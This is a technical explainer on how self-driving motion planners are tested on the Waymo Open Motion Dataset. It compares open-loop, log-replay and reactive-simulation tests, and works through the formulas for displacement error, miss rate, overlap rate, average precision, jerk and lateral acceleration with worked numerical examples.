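# Safety and comfort metrics for self-driving motion planning on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset

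## The recorded drives and the three ways of testing a planner on them

In a self-driving car, perception software turns camera, radar and laser measurements into a list of the objects around the car. A motion planner then chooses the path the car will take over the next few seconds and when it will reach each point. Few researchers have a fleet of cars to try their planners on, so many use recorded traffic instead. A common choice is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, first released in March 2021 by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Published comparisons that use it score a planner on how often it crashes, how far it strays from the recorded drive, how rough the ride is and how far it gets. The same score can mean quite different things depending on which of three kinds of test produced it.

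### Planning and prediction

The car that the planner controls is the ego vehicle, and every other road user, including pedestrians, is an agent. The planner receives a map and the recent movements of the ego vehicle and the agents, and it outputs a planned trajectory for the ego vehicle. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents DIPP, a typical modern planner. DIPP chooses an acceleration and a steering angle for each tenth of a second over five seconds, and a simple geometric model of a car converts those commands into positions.

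Planning depends on prediction, and the two are easy to confuse because both produce trajectories. A predictor estimates where an agent will go. A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so predictors usually output several possible trajectories with a probability for each. A planner has to choose one trajectory for the ego vehicle to drive. A prediction is right when it matches what the agent did, but two quite different plans for the same moment can both be safe.

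In one of DIPP's test scenes, the system predicted that a cyclist might move in front of the ego vehicle and planned to slow down. The cyclist never moved over, but the slower plan was the one that resembled the recorded drive. In simulation, Huang and colleagues found that giving the planner the agents' actual futures in place of its own predictions did not reduce failures. It failed in 6 of 100 scenes with the actual futures and 5 with the predictions. Failures rose to 19 with a crude predictor that assumed every agent would hold its speed and rate of turn.

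The ego vehicle also influences the other agents. For example, an oncoming driver may brake if the ego vehicle pulls out. Huang, Liu and Lv (2023) argue in *GameFormer* that predictors that ignore this influence make the planner react passively, when merging or turning left across traffic requires it to coordinate with others.

### What the dataset contains

The dataset contains 103,354 driving segments of 20 seconds each, 574 hours in total. Waymo's *About* page lists the locations as San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle. The files give the position, heading, size and velocity of every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist that the recording car's sensors picked up, ten times a second. A trajectory is therefore a table with one row per tenth of a second, and a car travelling at 10 m/s moves one metre between rows. Positions are in metres east, north and up from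 an origin that changes with each scene. A flag marks a row as invalid if the object was out of range or hidden. The map supplies lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, stop signs and speed bumps, and a separate record gives the state of the traffic lights at each step.

One of the tracks belongs to the recording car, which planning researchers treat as the ego vehicle. They compare plans with its recorded trajectory, which they often label "human" or "expert". According to Waymo's *Motion* page, however, the data mix manual and autonomous driving without marking which is which, so in some scenes the "human" driver was Waymo's own software.

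Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced the dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* and cut its segments into 9.1-second windows. Each window has 91 samples: ten of history, one for the current moment and 80 of future. They assigned 70% of the data to training and 15% each to validation and testing. Waymo withholds the futures of the test windows so that nobody can fit a model to them.

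The validation and test sets come in two versions. In the standard split, a model must predict the movements of up to eight objects per window. In the interactive split, it must predict only two, whose paths affect each other. In the validation set, 77.5% of these pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist. To check that the pairs interact, Ettinger and colleagues measured how much a model's forecast for one object changed when it was given the other's actual future. The change exceeded their threshold in 73% of pairs in the interactive split and 48% in the standard one. Waymo had searched a much larger stock of driving for such encounters, so even the standard split is busier than ordinary driving.

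Waymo has run public contests on these data. In the *Motion Prediction* contest, a model receives one second of history and predicts two positions per second for up to eight agents over the next eight seconds. Entrants in the *Interaction Prediction* contest predict the joint future of two agents and may submit up to six guesses, each with a confidence. For the *Sim Agents* contest, entrants simulate the road users in a scene and submit 32 versions of what might happen next. Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but the leaderboards on its *Challenges* page remain open.

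None of these contests ranks planners, so planning researchers have assembled their own test sets. For DIPP, Huang and colleagues drew a random tenth of the dataset, cut it into seven-second frames and simulated 100 scenes for 15 seconds each. The GameFormer tests use 400 nine-second scenes picked for their lane changes, merges and left turns. A planner's collision rate on the first set gives little indication of how it would rank on the second.

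The current version of the dataset, 1.3.1, dates from October 2025 and adds routes that the recording car could validly have taken, so researchers can compute the ego vehicle's progress along its route from the public files. The previous release, in October 2024, improved the timing of the traffic-light records, which matters for red-light violation counts in older studies. Waymo warns against using the dataset to judge any vehicle's real-world performance.

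### One left turn, tested three ways

In an invented but ordinary scene, the ego vehicle is waiting to make an unprotected left turn, which is a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. In the recording, one oncoming car passes, the ego vehicle pulls out behind it and settles at 5 m/s, and a car that had been waiting behind the ego vehicle follows it through the turn. A researcher gives this scene to a planner that would make the same turn one second later.

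In an **open-loop test**, the planner receives the history and proposes a trajectory, which the researcher compares with the recording without simulating any movement. Once both versions of the turn have reached a steady 5 m/s, the late plan is five metres from the recorded position at every step. The displacement error penalises the plan for all five metres, although waiting another second may have been safe. The collision check can wrongly penalise the delay too. Huang and colleagues count a collision wherever the plan touches an agent's recorded position, so they would count one when the recorded car behind rolls forward into the space where the late plan still has the ego vehicle standing.

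An open-loop test detects a plan that cuts across an oncoming car's path or that brakes or steers violently, but it cannot detect drift. Every plan starts from a state that the recording car reached, so if a planner ends each tenth of a second slightly too far left, its next plan still starts from the recorded position. On the road, those errors would accumulate until the car was in a position unlike anything in its training data. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a planning benchmark built on another public collection of drives, makes this its main criticism of open-loop scores, because they leave out the interaction between the ego vehicle and its surroundings, and therefore the long-term safety of the plan.

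In **log replay**, the ego vehicle drives in simulation. At each step it carries out the first tenth of a second of its plan, every other agent advances one row along its recorded track, and the planner plans again from the ego vehicle's new position. A 15-second scene takes 150 steps. Engineers call this a closed-loop test because each plan affects the starting point of the next. Drift shows up when the car leaves its route or hits something. Progress, jerk and sideways acceleration are measured on the simulated drive.

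The late left turn, however, still ends in a crash, because the car behind sets off when it did in the recording and hits the ego vehicle. *SimNet* (2021) shows how common such crashes can be. It trained a planner by imitation on a different collection of drives and tested it twice, first in log replay, where the other cars move as recorded, and then among simulated cars that respond to the ego vehicle. Rear collisions fell by 58, from 60 to 2, while front collisions stayed at 2. Cases in which the ego vehicle was too passive rose by 92, from 32 to 124. Some of the stalling had therefore gone unnoticed in log replay.

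Both of the Waymo planning studies acknowledge that replayed agents do not react, and they treat their scores as a lower bound on safety. That holds only if a reaction would always help the planner. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their simulator, *AETHER*, on a different set of recordings and found that log replay inflates total collisions but undercounts those the ego vehicle causes. One plausible reason for the undercount is that the recording contains only the traffic near the original car, so a planner that falls behind the original car's recorded position meets less traffic and can make a careless turn through an empty junction without a collision.

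Log replay still has advantages. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among reacting agents but tests it against replayed ones, because a test among simulated drivers would mix the planner's mistakes with the drivers' mistakes. Replay also gives every planner the same traffic, whenever it is tested.

**Reactive simulation.** The third test also lets the ego vehicle drive, but a model now moves the agents. The simplest version is in *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator that Waymo researchers built around this dataset. Each simulated car keeps to its recorded path, and a car-following rule adjusts its speed according to the distance and relative speed of whatever is directly ahead. In the left-turn scene, the car behind now brakes and waits, the ego vehicle completes its late turn, and only a one-second delay counts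 against the planner.

Rule-driven cars can also hide a worse planner's mistakes. If the planner pulls out in front of an oncoming car and the rule brakes that car in time, the simulator records no collision, though a real driver might not have been looking. Fu and colleagues suspect that planners trained among such cars learn to exploit them, because their own did far worse when they put it back among replayed traffic. *nuPlan-R* argues that rule-driven cars lack the variety of human drivers, and replaces them with agents that learned their behaviour from data.

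Learned agents themselves need to be tested on how they respond to a vehicle they do not control. The Sim Agents contest does not test this, because one model moves the ego vehicle and all the agents together. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from its recorded drive by turning elsewhere, shifting sideways or changing its speed. When the agents replayed their recordings, the ego vehicle was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose the scenes for conflict, so this figure does not estimate how often replay fails in general. Judging a planner in these scenes requires simulated agents that respond sensibly, but recordings cannot show whether real drivers would have responded in the same way.

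### The planners under comparison

Four kinds of planner appear repeatedly in the published results. One is imitation learning, which trains a neural network to reproduce the recorded trajectory from the recorded situation. Once the ego vehicle drifts into a situation that the recordings never contained, the network has no example to follow and its errors compound.

Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded drives to train a network to earn as much reward as possible. The usual example is conservative Q-learning (CQL). Huang and colleagues rewarded it for the distance covered at each step and for reaching the goal.

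The intelligent driver model (IDM) is a car-following formula that sets the ego vehicle's acceleration based on its own speed and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. As a planner, it controls only speed along a fixed route. Waymax also uses it to move agents.

In the last kind, a network proposes a trajectory and predicts how the other agents will move, and an optimiser then adjusts the trajectory to reduce a weighted sum of penalties for discomfort, leaving the lane, running red lights and coming too close to others. DIPP needed 1.78 seconds per plan on a desktop processor, while the simulation steps are a tenth of a second apart. The delay does not lower its scores because the simulation pauses while the planner computes.

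## How displacement error, miss rate and overlap rate are computed

Most accuracy metrics in planning papers were first used to evaluate prediction models. Ettinger and colleagues defined a set of them when they released the dataset, and Waymo's contests adopted the set with small changes. Planning researchers kept the names but changed some of the rules, so a planning paper's "miss rate" can be based on a much more lenient definition of a miss than the one used for a Waymo leaderboard.

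### Displacement error

Take one agent and one predicted trajectory. At time step $t$ the agent's recorded position is $\hat s_t$ and its predicted position is $s_t$, both points on the ground in metres. The displacement error at that step is the straight-line distance between them. Averaging it over all $T$ steps gives the average displacement error (ADE), and the value at the last step is the final displacement error (FDE):

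$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat s_t-s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat s_T-s_T\rVert$$

A prediction that is off by 1, 2 and 3 m at three successive steps has an ADE of 2 m and an FDE of 3 m. Errors usually grow with time, so FDE is usually larger than ADE.

Waymo computes each contest metric at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Predictions contain two positions per second, so the average displacement error (ADE) at 5 seconds averages the first ten of the 16 positions.

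The contests allow up to six guesses, and minADE is the ADE of whichever guess came closest:

$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat s_t-s^{k}_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_{k}\lVert \hat s_T-s^{k}_T\rVert$$

Here $k$ indexes the guesses. The guess with the lowest ADE may not have the lowest FDE, so a predictor's minADE and minFDE for one car can come from different trajectories.

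When two agents affect each other, a guess is a pair of trajectories, one per agent. Waymo averages the error over both agents first and only then picks the best guess:

$$\text{minADE}_{\text{pair}}=\min_{k}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat s_{a,t}-s^{k}_{a,t}\rVert$$

Taking the minimum over guesses before averaging over cars can give a much lower error than averaging first. Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and car A goes first while car B waits. A predictor makes two guesses, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. In the first, A's trajectory is off by 0.5 m and B's by 5 m. In the second, the errors are reversed. Scoring the cars separately gives each an excellent minADE of 0.5 m, even though neither guess matches what happened and the first is a crash. The pair formula gives (0.5 + 5) / 2 = 2.75 m for either guess.

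Many predictors treat each agent separately, so they have no paired guesses to submit. Ettinger and colleagues built pairs from such a model's output by forming all 36 combinations of its six guesses for each of the two agents and keeping the six with the highest product of probabilities. They also trained a simple network on pairs and compared it with the same network trained on single agents. For pairs of vehicles, both networks had a minADE of 0.65 m at 3 seconds. At 8 seconds, the network trained on pairs had a lower error, 3.81 m against 4.16 m.

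Researchers score a planner on one trajectory because the car can drive only one. The planners DIPP and GameFormer generate several candidate futures and base their plan on the most probable one. If researchers scored the best of six plans instead, a planner could get a small error for a plan that follows the recording, even if the car drove a different plan that swerves.

In planning papers, the "planning error" at 1, 3 and 5 seconds is the displacement error of a single plan at each of those times. Each value is the FDE the plan would have if it ended at that time, with no averaging over time. In some of DIPP's results, "planning error" is instead the mean of the three values, so errors of 0.227, 1.187 and 3.335 m become a planning error of 1.583 m. That mean is not an ADE. For example, a plan that brakes 0.24 m/s² harder than the recorded driver throughout is 0.12 m behind after one second,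 1.08 m after three and 3 m after five. The mean of those three errors is 1.4 m, while the ADE over fifty steps is about 1.03 m.

DIPP's "prediction error" also differs from minADE. It is the ADE of the most probable joint future for all the surrounding agents, whereas minADE uses whichever prediction turns out to be closest to the actual outcome. DIPP's measure is more useful for a planner, which has to act before the outcome is known.

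### The miss test

An average distance is sensitive to outliers. One 60 m error among 99 errors of 1 m raises the average from 1 m to 1.59 m. A miss rate avoids this by counting each prediction as a hit or a miss. In Argoverse, another dataset of recorded traffic, a prediction more than 2 m off is a miss. Ettinger and colleagues considered a single distance too crude for predictions that run to eight seconds and cover both pedestrians and fast cars. They wanted a stricter test for slow agents and for the near future, and to treat errors across the road (wrong lane) differently from errors along it (wrong speed).

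Waymo's contest version runs as follows.

1. Subtract the predicted position at time $T$ from the recorded one. The result is an arrow on the map, say 2 m east and 1 m north.
2. Rotate the arrow so that one axis points along the agent's recorded heading. The error now has a lengthwise part and a sideways part.
3. Look up the tolerances for $T$. They are 1 m sideways and 2 m lengthwise at 3 seconds, 1.8 and 3.6 m at 5 seconds, and 3 and 6 m at 8 seconds.
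4. Multiply both by a factor that depends on the agent's speed $v$ at the start. The factor is 0.5 below 1.4 m/s and 1 above 11 m/s. In between it rises in a straight line: $0.5+0.5\,(v-1.4)/(11-1.4)$.
5. Call the guess a hit if both parts of the error are under their tolerances. If none of the guesses is a hit, the agent counts as one miss.

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of agents that the model had to predict. For a pair, one and the same guess must be a hit for both agents. The combined effect of time and speed on the tolerances is large:

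| Speed at the start | Sideways / lengthwise at 3 s | at 5 s | at 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s or less | 0.50 / 1.00 m | 0.90 / 1.80 m | 1.50 / 3.00 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.69 / 1.38 m | 1.24 / 2.48 m | 2.06 / 4.13 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.95 / 1.90 m | 1.71 / 3.41 m | 2.84 / 5.69 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.00 / 2.00 m | 1.80 / 3.60 m | 3.00 / 6.00 m |

Only the speed at the start counts, so cars waiting at a junction get the tightest tolerances in the table, even though it is hard to predict whether and when they will set off.

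The 2021 paper by Ettinger and colleagues rotates the error by the agent's heading at time 0, when the prediction is made, while Waymo's contest pages rotate it by the recorded heading at time $T$. The two headings are the same on a straight road but differ after a turn. For example, a car might enter a junction northbound at 10 m/s and leave it westbound, and a prediction might get the turn right but be 3 m short after five seconds. Relative to the westbound heading, this is a lengthwise error within the 3.41 m tolerance, so the prediction is a hit, but relative to the northbound heading, it is a sideways error over the 1.71 m tolerance, so the prediction is a miss.

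The other disagreement is over which speed scales the tolerances. The contest pages scale both by the agent's overall initial speed, while the paper's formula scales the lengthwise tolerance by lengthwise speed and the sideways tolerance by sideways speed. Cars hardly move sideways, so if those speeds are in the car's own frame, the sideways tolerance would stay at half its full value however fast the car was going. At 5 seconds that is 0.9 m, compared with 1.71 m under the contest rule for a car at 10 m/s.

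Both texts also leave out the absolute-value signs that the comparison needs. Without them, a prediction could overshoot by any distance and still count as a hit, because the error would be negative and so below the tolerance. This is surely an oversight. Waymo publishes the metrics code in the dataset's GitHub repository, and anyone reproducing a published miss rate should follow that code and check which heading it uses.

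### Two plans for one car

The difference between a distance and a miss is easiest to see with numbers. A car starts at 10 m/s on a straight road, and a researcher scores two plans for it at 5 seconds. The speed factor is

$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{10-1.4}{11-1.4}\approx 0.948$$

and the tolerances are 1.8 × 0.948 ≈ 1.71 m sideways and 3.6 × 0.948 ≈ 3.41 m lengthwise. The slow plan ends 3 m behind the recorded position, in the right lane. The drifting plan ends level with the recorded position but 2 m to the left.

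| Plan | FDE | Official miss test | GameFormer's 4.5 m rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plan, 3 m behind | 3 m | hit | hit |
| Drifting plan, 2 m to the left | 2 m | miss | hit |

The drifting plan has the better FDE, but it is the only plan that fails the official test. Most drivers would agree with that result, because a 2 m wide car that ends 2 m left of centre in a 3.5 m wide lane has 1.25 m of its body over the line.

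The official test can also pass a plan that causes a collision. A plan that ends 3 m ahead of the recorded position is a hit with the same FDE as the slow plan. But if the recorded driver had stopped 2 m behind a queue, this fast plan would end 1 m inside the last car. The formulas for displacement error and misses don't include the positions of other road users, so the score is the same whether the 3 m error is harmless or causes a crash. The drifting plan likewise gets the same score whether the lane to its left is empty or full of oncoming traffic.

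The lengthwise tolerance is also stricter than it looks, because a car at 10 m/s covers 3.41 m in about a third of a second. A plan that averages 0.7 m/s too slow over the five seconds falls outside it, and so does one that follows the recorded path exactly and at the recorded speed but 0.35 seconds late.

Planning papers often use a simpler miss test than the official one. GameFormer's tests count a miss when the planned position at 5 seconds is more than 4.5 m from the recorded one, in any direction and at any speed, so the acceptable end points fill a circle of about 64 m². The official region is a rectangle of about 23 m² for the car that starts at 10 m/s, and only 6.5 m² for a car that starts from rest.

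In the left turn from the previous section, the ego vehicle starts from rest and, in the recording, has reached a steady 5 m/s by the time of scoring. A plan that pulls out half a second late is then 2.5 m behind. That is a miss under the official rule, which allows 1.8 m at 5 seconds, but not under GameFormer's. A plan that pulls out a full second late is a miss under both.

Under GameFormer's rule, the planner gets one attempt, whereas under the official rule, a predictor passes if any of six attempts is good enough. GameFormer's rule is stricter in this respect but looser in another, so there is no simple conversion between the two miss rates.

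### Overlap rate and collision rate

Overlap rate is the only official metric that involves other road users. Unlike minADE and miss rate, it uses only the model's highest-confidence prediction. At each time step, the evaluator places a box with the agent's length and width at the predicted position and checks whether it intersects the recorded box of any other object. A trajectory counts as one overlap if this happens at any step up to $T$, regardless of how many times it happens or how severe the collision is. In the challenge for pairs of agents, an overlap also occurs when the two predicted boxes intersect each other, and each pair counts at most once.

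Contest entries contain positions but no headings, so the evaluator has to infer which way each box points. Ettinger and colleagues use the direction from one predicted point to the next. This works for a moving car, but when a car barely moves, a few centimetres of jitter in the prediction can swing its box round and into neighbouring cars in a dense queue. The overlap check can also miss collisions if it runs only at the submitted points, which are half a second apart. A car at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time, more than its own length, so it can pass straight through a pedestrian undetected.

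The overlap rate ignores objects that were not visible at the moment of prediction. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck two seconds later, a predicted car trajectory through that spot does not count as an overlap. This is fair for scoring predictions, because the model had no data on the pedestrian. But it makes the overlap rate an incomplete measure of safety, since a careful driver slows down beside a parked truck in case someone steps out.

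Overlap rates are far higher than any plausible crash rate because they count overlaps in forecasts, not real accidents. For vehicles in the standard validation set, Ettinger and colleagues found overlaps in 38.4% of trajectories from a constant-velocity model and 27.9% of those from their LSTM, a neural network that reads the agent's recent movements step by step. In the interactive set, the figures were 44.2% and 36.3%. When one driver is following another and both brake, a constant-velocity forecast can send the rear car through the back of the one in front. A high overlap rate shows that the forecasts do not fit the scene around them.

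A model can have a lower displacement error than another model but a higher overlap rate. For pedestrians in the interactive set, the LSTM's most confident trajectories overlapped with something slightly more often than the constant-velocity model's, 32.3% against 30.6%. Yet for pairs that included a pedestrian in the same set, the LSTM's minADE at 8 seconds was lower, 2.73 m against 3.62 m. Part of the reason may be that the LSTM made six predictions. minADE is computed from the best one and overlap rate from the most confident one, which may be a different trajectory.

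Planning papers report a collision rate for the ego vehicle's plan, but not all of them use boxes to detect contact. DIPP's evaluation covers each object with a set of circles and records a collision when the centres of two circles from different objects come closer than a threshold. This is quick to compute, but circles fit a car badly. Three equal circles that completely cover a car 4.8 m long and 2 m wide each need a radius of 1.28 m, so they extend 0.28 m beyond the car's sides. Two such cars that pass each other with a gap of half a metre can then register as a collision. With a radius of 1 m, the circles stay within the sides, but the corners stick out by 0.28 m, and a corner-to-corner collision can go unrecorded. Papers that test the same plan with different circles, or with circles in one and boxes in another, may therefore report different collision results.

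### Average precision

The contests rank models by mean average precision (mAP) rather than by displacement error or miss rate. mAP also takes account of how well a model's confidences match its accuracy. Ettinger and colleagues borrowed it from research on detecting objects in photographs.

To compute average precision, the evaluator sorts all guesses for a group of agents by confidence, highest first, and marks each one as a hit or not using the miss test above. At each point in the list, precision is the share of guesses so far that are hits, and recall is the share of agents with at least one hit so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

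Waymo gives an example with one pair of agents and four predictions, with confidences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the prediction at 0.5 is a hit. Precision and recall are both zero after the first prediction. After the second, precision is 50% and recall is 100%, so the average precision is 0.5. If the model had ranked the correct prediction first, with the same trajectories, the average precision would have been 1, but minADE and the miss rate would not have changed. The confidences affect average precision only through their order, and they need not add up to one.

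Each agent can contribute at most one true hit to this list. If two of a model's guesses for an agent match the recording, plain mAP counts the less confident one as an error, while soft mAP ignores it. For example, suppose a model has two matching guesses for car A, with confidences 0.9 and 0.8, and one for car B at 0.7. Under plain mAP the list is hit, error, hit, and the average precision is about 0.83. Under soft mAP it is 1. Waymo ranked entries in the pair contest by plain mAP in 2021. Both prediction contests now use soft mAP, with miss rate as the secondary measure.

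Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for eight groups of agents, which the evaluator sorts by the shape of their recorded trajectory. Three groups cover roughly straight driving (straight ahead, bearing left and bearing right), two cover left and right turns, two cover left and right U-turns, and one covers stationary agents. The groups have equal weight and U-turns are much rarer than straight drives, so each U-turn affects the score far more. For pairs of agents, the group depends on the first agent's trajectory, and the order of the agents is arbitrary. The leaderboard score averages mAP over three object types and three evaluation times. Waymo changed the grouping rules in March 2024, which shifted the scores slightly, so mAP figures from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

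### More guesses, smaller error

minADE is computed from the best guess in a set, so adding a guess never raises it and can lower it even if the model has learned nothing more about traffic. Suppose a model can only narrow a car's final position to a 12 m stretch of road, with every point equally likely. One guess in the middle is off by 3 m on average. With six guesses spread evenly along the stretch, the closest one is off by 0.5 m on average.

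Ettinger and colleagues computed minADE and mAP for their best LSTM while varying the number of guesses it made. The minADE kept improving as the number rose, but mAP peaked at three guesses for the 3- and 5-second scores and at six for the 8-second score. The later peak makes sense, since a car can follow more different paths in eight seconds than in three. At 3 seconds, extra guesses raised recall, because one of them was more likely to be right, but the area under the precision-recall curve shrank because the added wrong guesses outweighed the added hits.

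For vehicles in the standard validation set at 8 seconds, the researchers' constant-velocity baseline had a minADE of 11.0 m and their full LSTM 1.34 m. The constant-velocity model made one prediction and the LSTM made six, so some of that eightfold gap comes from the number of attempts. The selection of agents widened it further, because the researchers preferred agents that did not move in a straight line at constant speed, and a constant-velocity model gets those wrong.

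Comparisons between versions of the LSTM are cleaner, since all of them had six guesses. With only the agents' recent movements as input, the network had a minADE of 2.63 m and missed 67% of vehicles. Adding the map reduced these to 1.54 m and 32%, and adding information about how the agents interact reduced them further to 1.36 m and 26%. Adding the traffic lights as well changed almost nothing (1.34 m and 25%). This is surprising for city driving, but perhaps the behaviour of the surrounding cars already reveals most of what a traffic light would.

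The problem of extra guesses doesn't arise for planners, because each produces only one plan. But when a paper supports its planner with prediction scores, readers need to know whether each score describes the best of several guesses or the most probable one.

### Prediction scores from 2021 to 2026

The 2021 LSTM baseline did poorly on pairs of agents. With all its inputs, it had a minADE of 2.42 m at 8 seconds for two vehicles, missed 66% of such pairs and had an mAP of 0.08. For pairs with a pedestrian, its miss rate in the validation set was 100%, meaning that none of its six guesses came within tolerance for both agents in any scene, so its mAP was zero. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to harder scenes and partly to their method, which assembled pairs from separate predictions.

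The leaderboard average covers all object types and all three times, including the easier 3-second score. On that basis the comparison in the GameFormer paper gives the LSTM baseline a minADE of 1.91 m, a miss rate of 77.5% and an mAP of 0.052. Among published results for the interactive validation scenes, Wizwand's *Joint Motion Prediction on Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) (val)* shows the highest average mAP for PTR, a model from February 2026:

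| Model | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline (2021) | 1.91 m | 5.03 m | 77.5% | 0.052 |
| MTR, figures from 2022 | 0.91 m | 2.05 m | 43.7% | 0.199 |
| MTR, figures from 2026 | 0.96 m | 2.16 m | 45.0% | 0.210 |
| PTR (2026) | 0.95 m | 2.20 m | 44.9% | 0.217 |

Wizwand collects results from papers, while Waymo's own leaderboard uses the hidden test scenes and soft mAP, so its order may differ. Most of the progress in the table came early. MTR, a neural network from 2022, halved the baseline's distance error and roughly quadrupled its mAP. Gains since then have been so small that which model is best depends on the metric. PTR has the best mAP, but the 2022 figures for MTR are better on distance and misses. The 2022 and 2026 mAP figures for MTR also differ by more than PTR's lead over the 2026 figure, so a lead of less than a point may come from the training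 run.

Even now, the best of six guesses is outside the tolerances for nearly half of the pairs, while GameFormer's planner has a miss rate of 7.5% for its single plan. The gap is weak evidence that planning is easier than prediction, because the tests differ. The pair test requires both agents to be right at once, uses the narrow rectangles and includes the 8-second score, while the planner's test covers one vehicle and five seconds and uses a circle with a radius of 4.5 m.

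Two versions of GameFormer's predictor rank differently depending on the metric. One predicts six joint futures for the two agents directly. The other makes 64 predictions for each agent separately, merges them into six and then combines these into pairs. The joint version had a lower minADE (0.92 m against 0.97 m) and a lower miss rate (45.3% against 49.3%). The 64-prediction version had a higher mAP (0.192 against 0.138) and would have ranked higher under the contest's rule. For the planner, the researchers chose the joint version, which was more accurate and needed less computation.

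## How jerk and lateral acceleration are computed, and the limits people tolerate

A plan can follow the recorded drive almost exactly and still give passengers an unpleasant ride. If it swings 5 cm ahead of the recorded position and then 5 cm behind it once a second, its ADE is only about 3 cm, but its acceleration peaks at 2 m/s², as strong as firm everyday braking. Planning papers therefore report comfort separately, usually as longitudinal jerk and lateral acceleration. Both are computed from the same positions and headings as the displacement error, but the calculation magnifies small errors in them. One of the limits researchers apply is based on standing subway riders, and another is based on expert drivers.

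### From positions to accelerations

A trajectory gives a position $(x_t, y_t)$ and a heading $\theta_t$ every $\Delta t = 0.1$ s. The speed is the distance covered along the heading in one step, divided by the length of the step. Taking differences again gives the longitudinal acceleration $a_t$ and the longitudinal jerk $j_t$:

$$v_t=\frac{(x_{t+1}-x_t)\cos\theta_t+(y_{t+1}-y_t)\sin\theta_t}{\Delta t}\qquad a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t}\qquad j_t=\frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{\Delta t}$$

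Computing one value of jerk requires four successive positions. Suppose a car on a straight road moves 1.000 m, 1.000 m and 1.001 m in three steps of 0.1 s. Its speeds are 10, 10 and 10.01 m/s, and its accelerations are 0 and 0.1 m/s², so the extra millimetre in the last step produces a jerk of 1 m/s³.

Lateral acceleration is the speed multiplied by the turning rate $\omega_t$, in radians per second:

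$$\omega_t=\frac{\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t}{\Delta t}\qquad a^{\text{lat}}_t=v_t\,\omega_t$$

Most planning papers use a simple vehicle model, the kinematic bicycle model, to relate steering to lateral acceleration. It merges the front wheels into one and the rear wheels into another, and assumes the tyres never slip. With a wheelbase $L$ and a steering angle $\delta$, a car moving at speed $v$ follows a circle of radius $R=L/\tan\delta$, so its turning rate is $v/R$ and its lateral acceleration is $v^2/R$. At 10 m/s on a 50 m radius, the car turns at 0.2 radians per second, or about 1.1° per 0.1 s step, and its lateral acceleration is 2 m/s². At 20 m/s on the same bend, its lateral acceleration would be 8 m/s².

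DIPP uses this model too, and Huang and colleagues compute its comfort scores back from the resulting positions and headings.

The computed lateral acceleration depends on which point of the car the positions describe. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, measure at the rear axle, where the model's velocity always points along the heading. If the positions mark the middle of the car, perhaps 1.5 m further forward, that point also swings sideways as the car begins to turn. When the turning rate climbs from 0 to 0.2 radians per second in one second, this swing adds 0.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

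There are also two definitions of jerk in a bend. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take differences of the longitudinal and lateral accelerations separately. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) differentiates the whole acceleration vector, whose direction rotates with the car, and gets extra terms:

$$j^{\text{long}}=\ddot v-v\,\omega^2\qquad j^{\text{lat}}=2\dot v\,\omega+v\,\dot\omega$$

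On the bend with a 50 m radius, at a steady 10 m/s, the vector formula gives a longitudinal jerk of −0.4 m/s³, while differencing longitudinal and lateral acceleration separately gives zero. Zero is closer to what a passenger feels, because the seat turns with the car and the sideways push stays constant.

### What a centimetre of noise does

Writing the jerk on a straight road directly in terms of four positions $p_0$ to $p_3$ along it shows why it is so fragile:

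$$j=\frac{p_3-3p_2+3p_1-p_0}{\Delta t^3}$$

The denominator is 0.001 s³, so the division multiplies every position error by a thousand. If each position has an independent random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 cm, the standard deviation of the jerk is

$$\sigma_j=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1^2+3^2+3^2+1^2}}{\Delta t^3}=\frac{0.01\times\sqrt{20}}{0.001}\approx 45\ \text{m/s}^3$$

A 1 cm position error causes an error of 0.14 m/s in speed and 2.4 m/s² in acceleration. Even rounding perfect positions to the nearest millimetre produces a jerk error of about 1.3 m/s³. Lateral acceleration is less sensitive to measurement error. A heading error of 0.1° at 10 m/s changes it by about 0.25 m/s².

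Real tracking errors are usually less harmful than this, because neighbouring positions tend to be wrong in the same direction and a constant offset cancels out. But noise does cause problems in practice. In *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar*, Bae, Moon and colleagues (2020) drove a small Kia autonomously around a 1.3 km course and measured its acceleration with a sensor. They could not check whether the drive stayed within the jerk limits they had set, because noise in the acceleration readings caused spikes in the jerk. They had to differentiate only once, whereas computing jerk from positions takes three differentiations.

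Noise also biases comparisons with human drivers. A planner's positions come from the bicycle model and have no sensor error, while the recorded drive contains any remaining tracking error. If a researcher computes both jerks the same way with little smoothing, the recorded drive will look rougher than it was, and a planner can seem smoother than a human for that reason alone.

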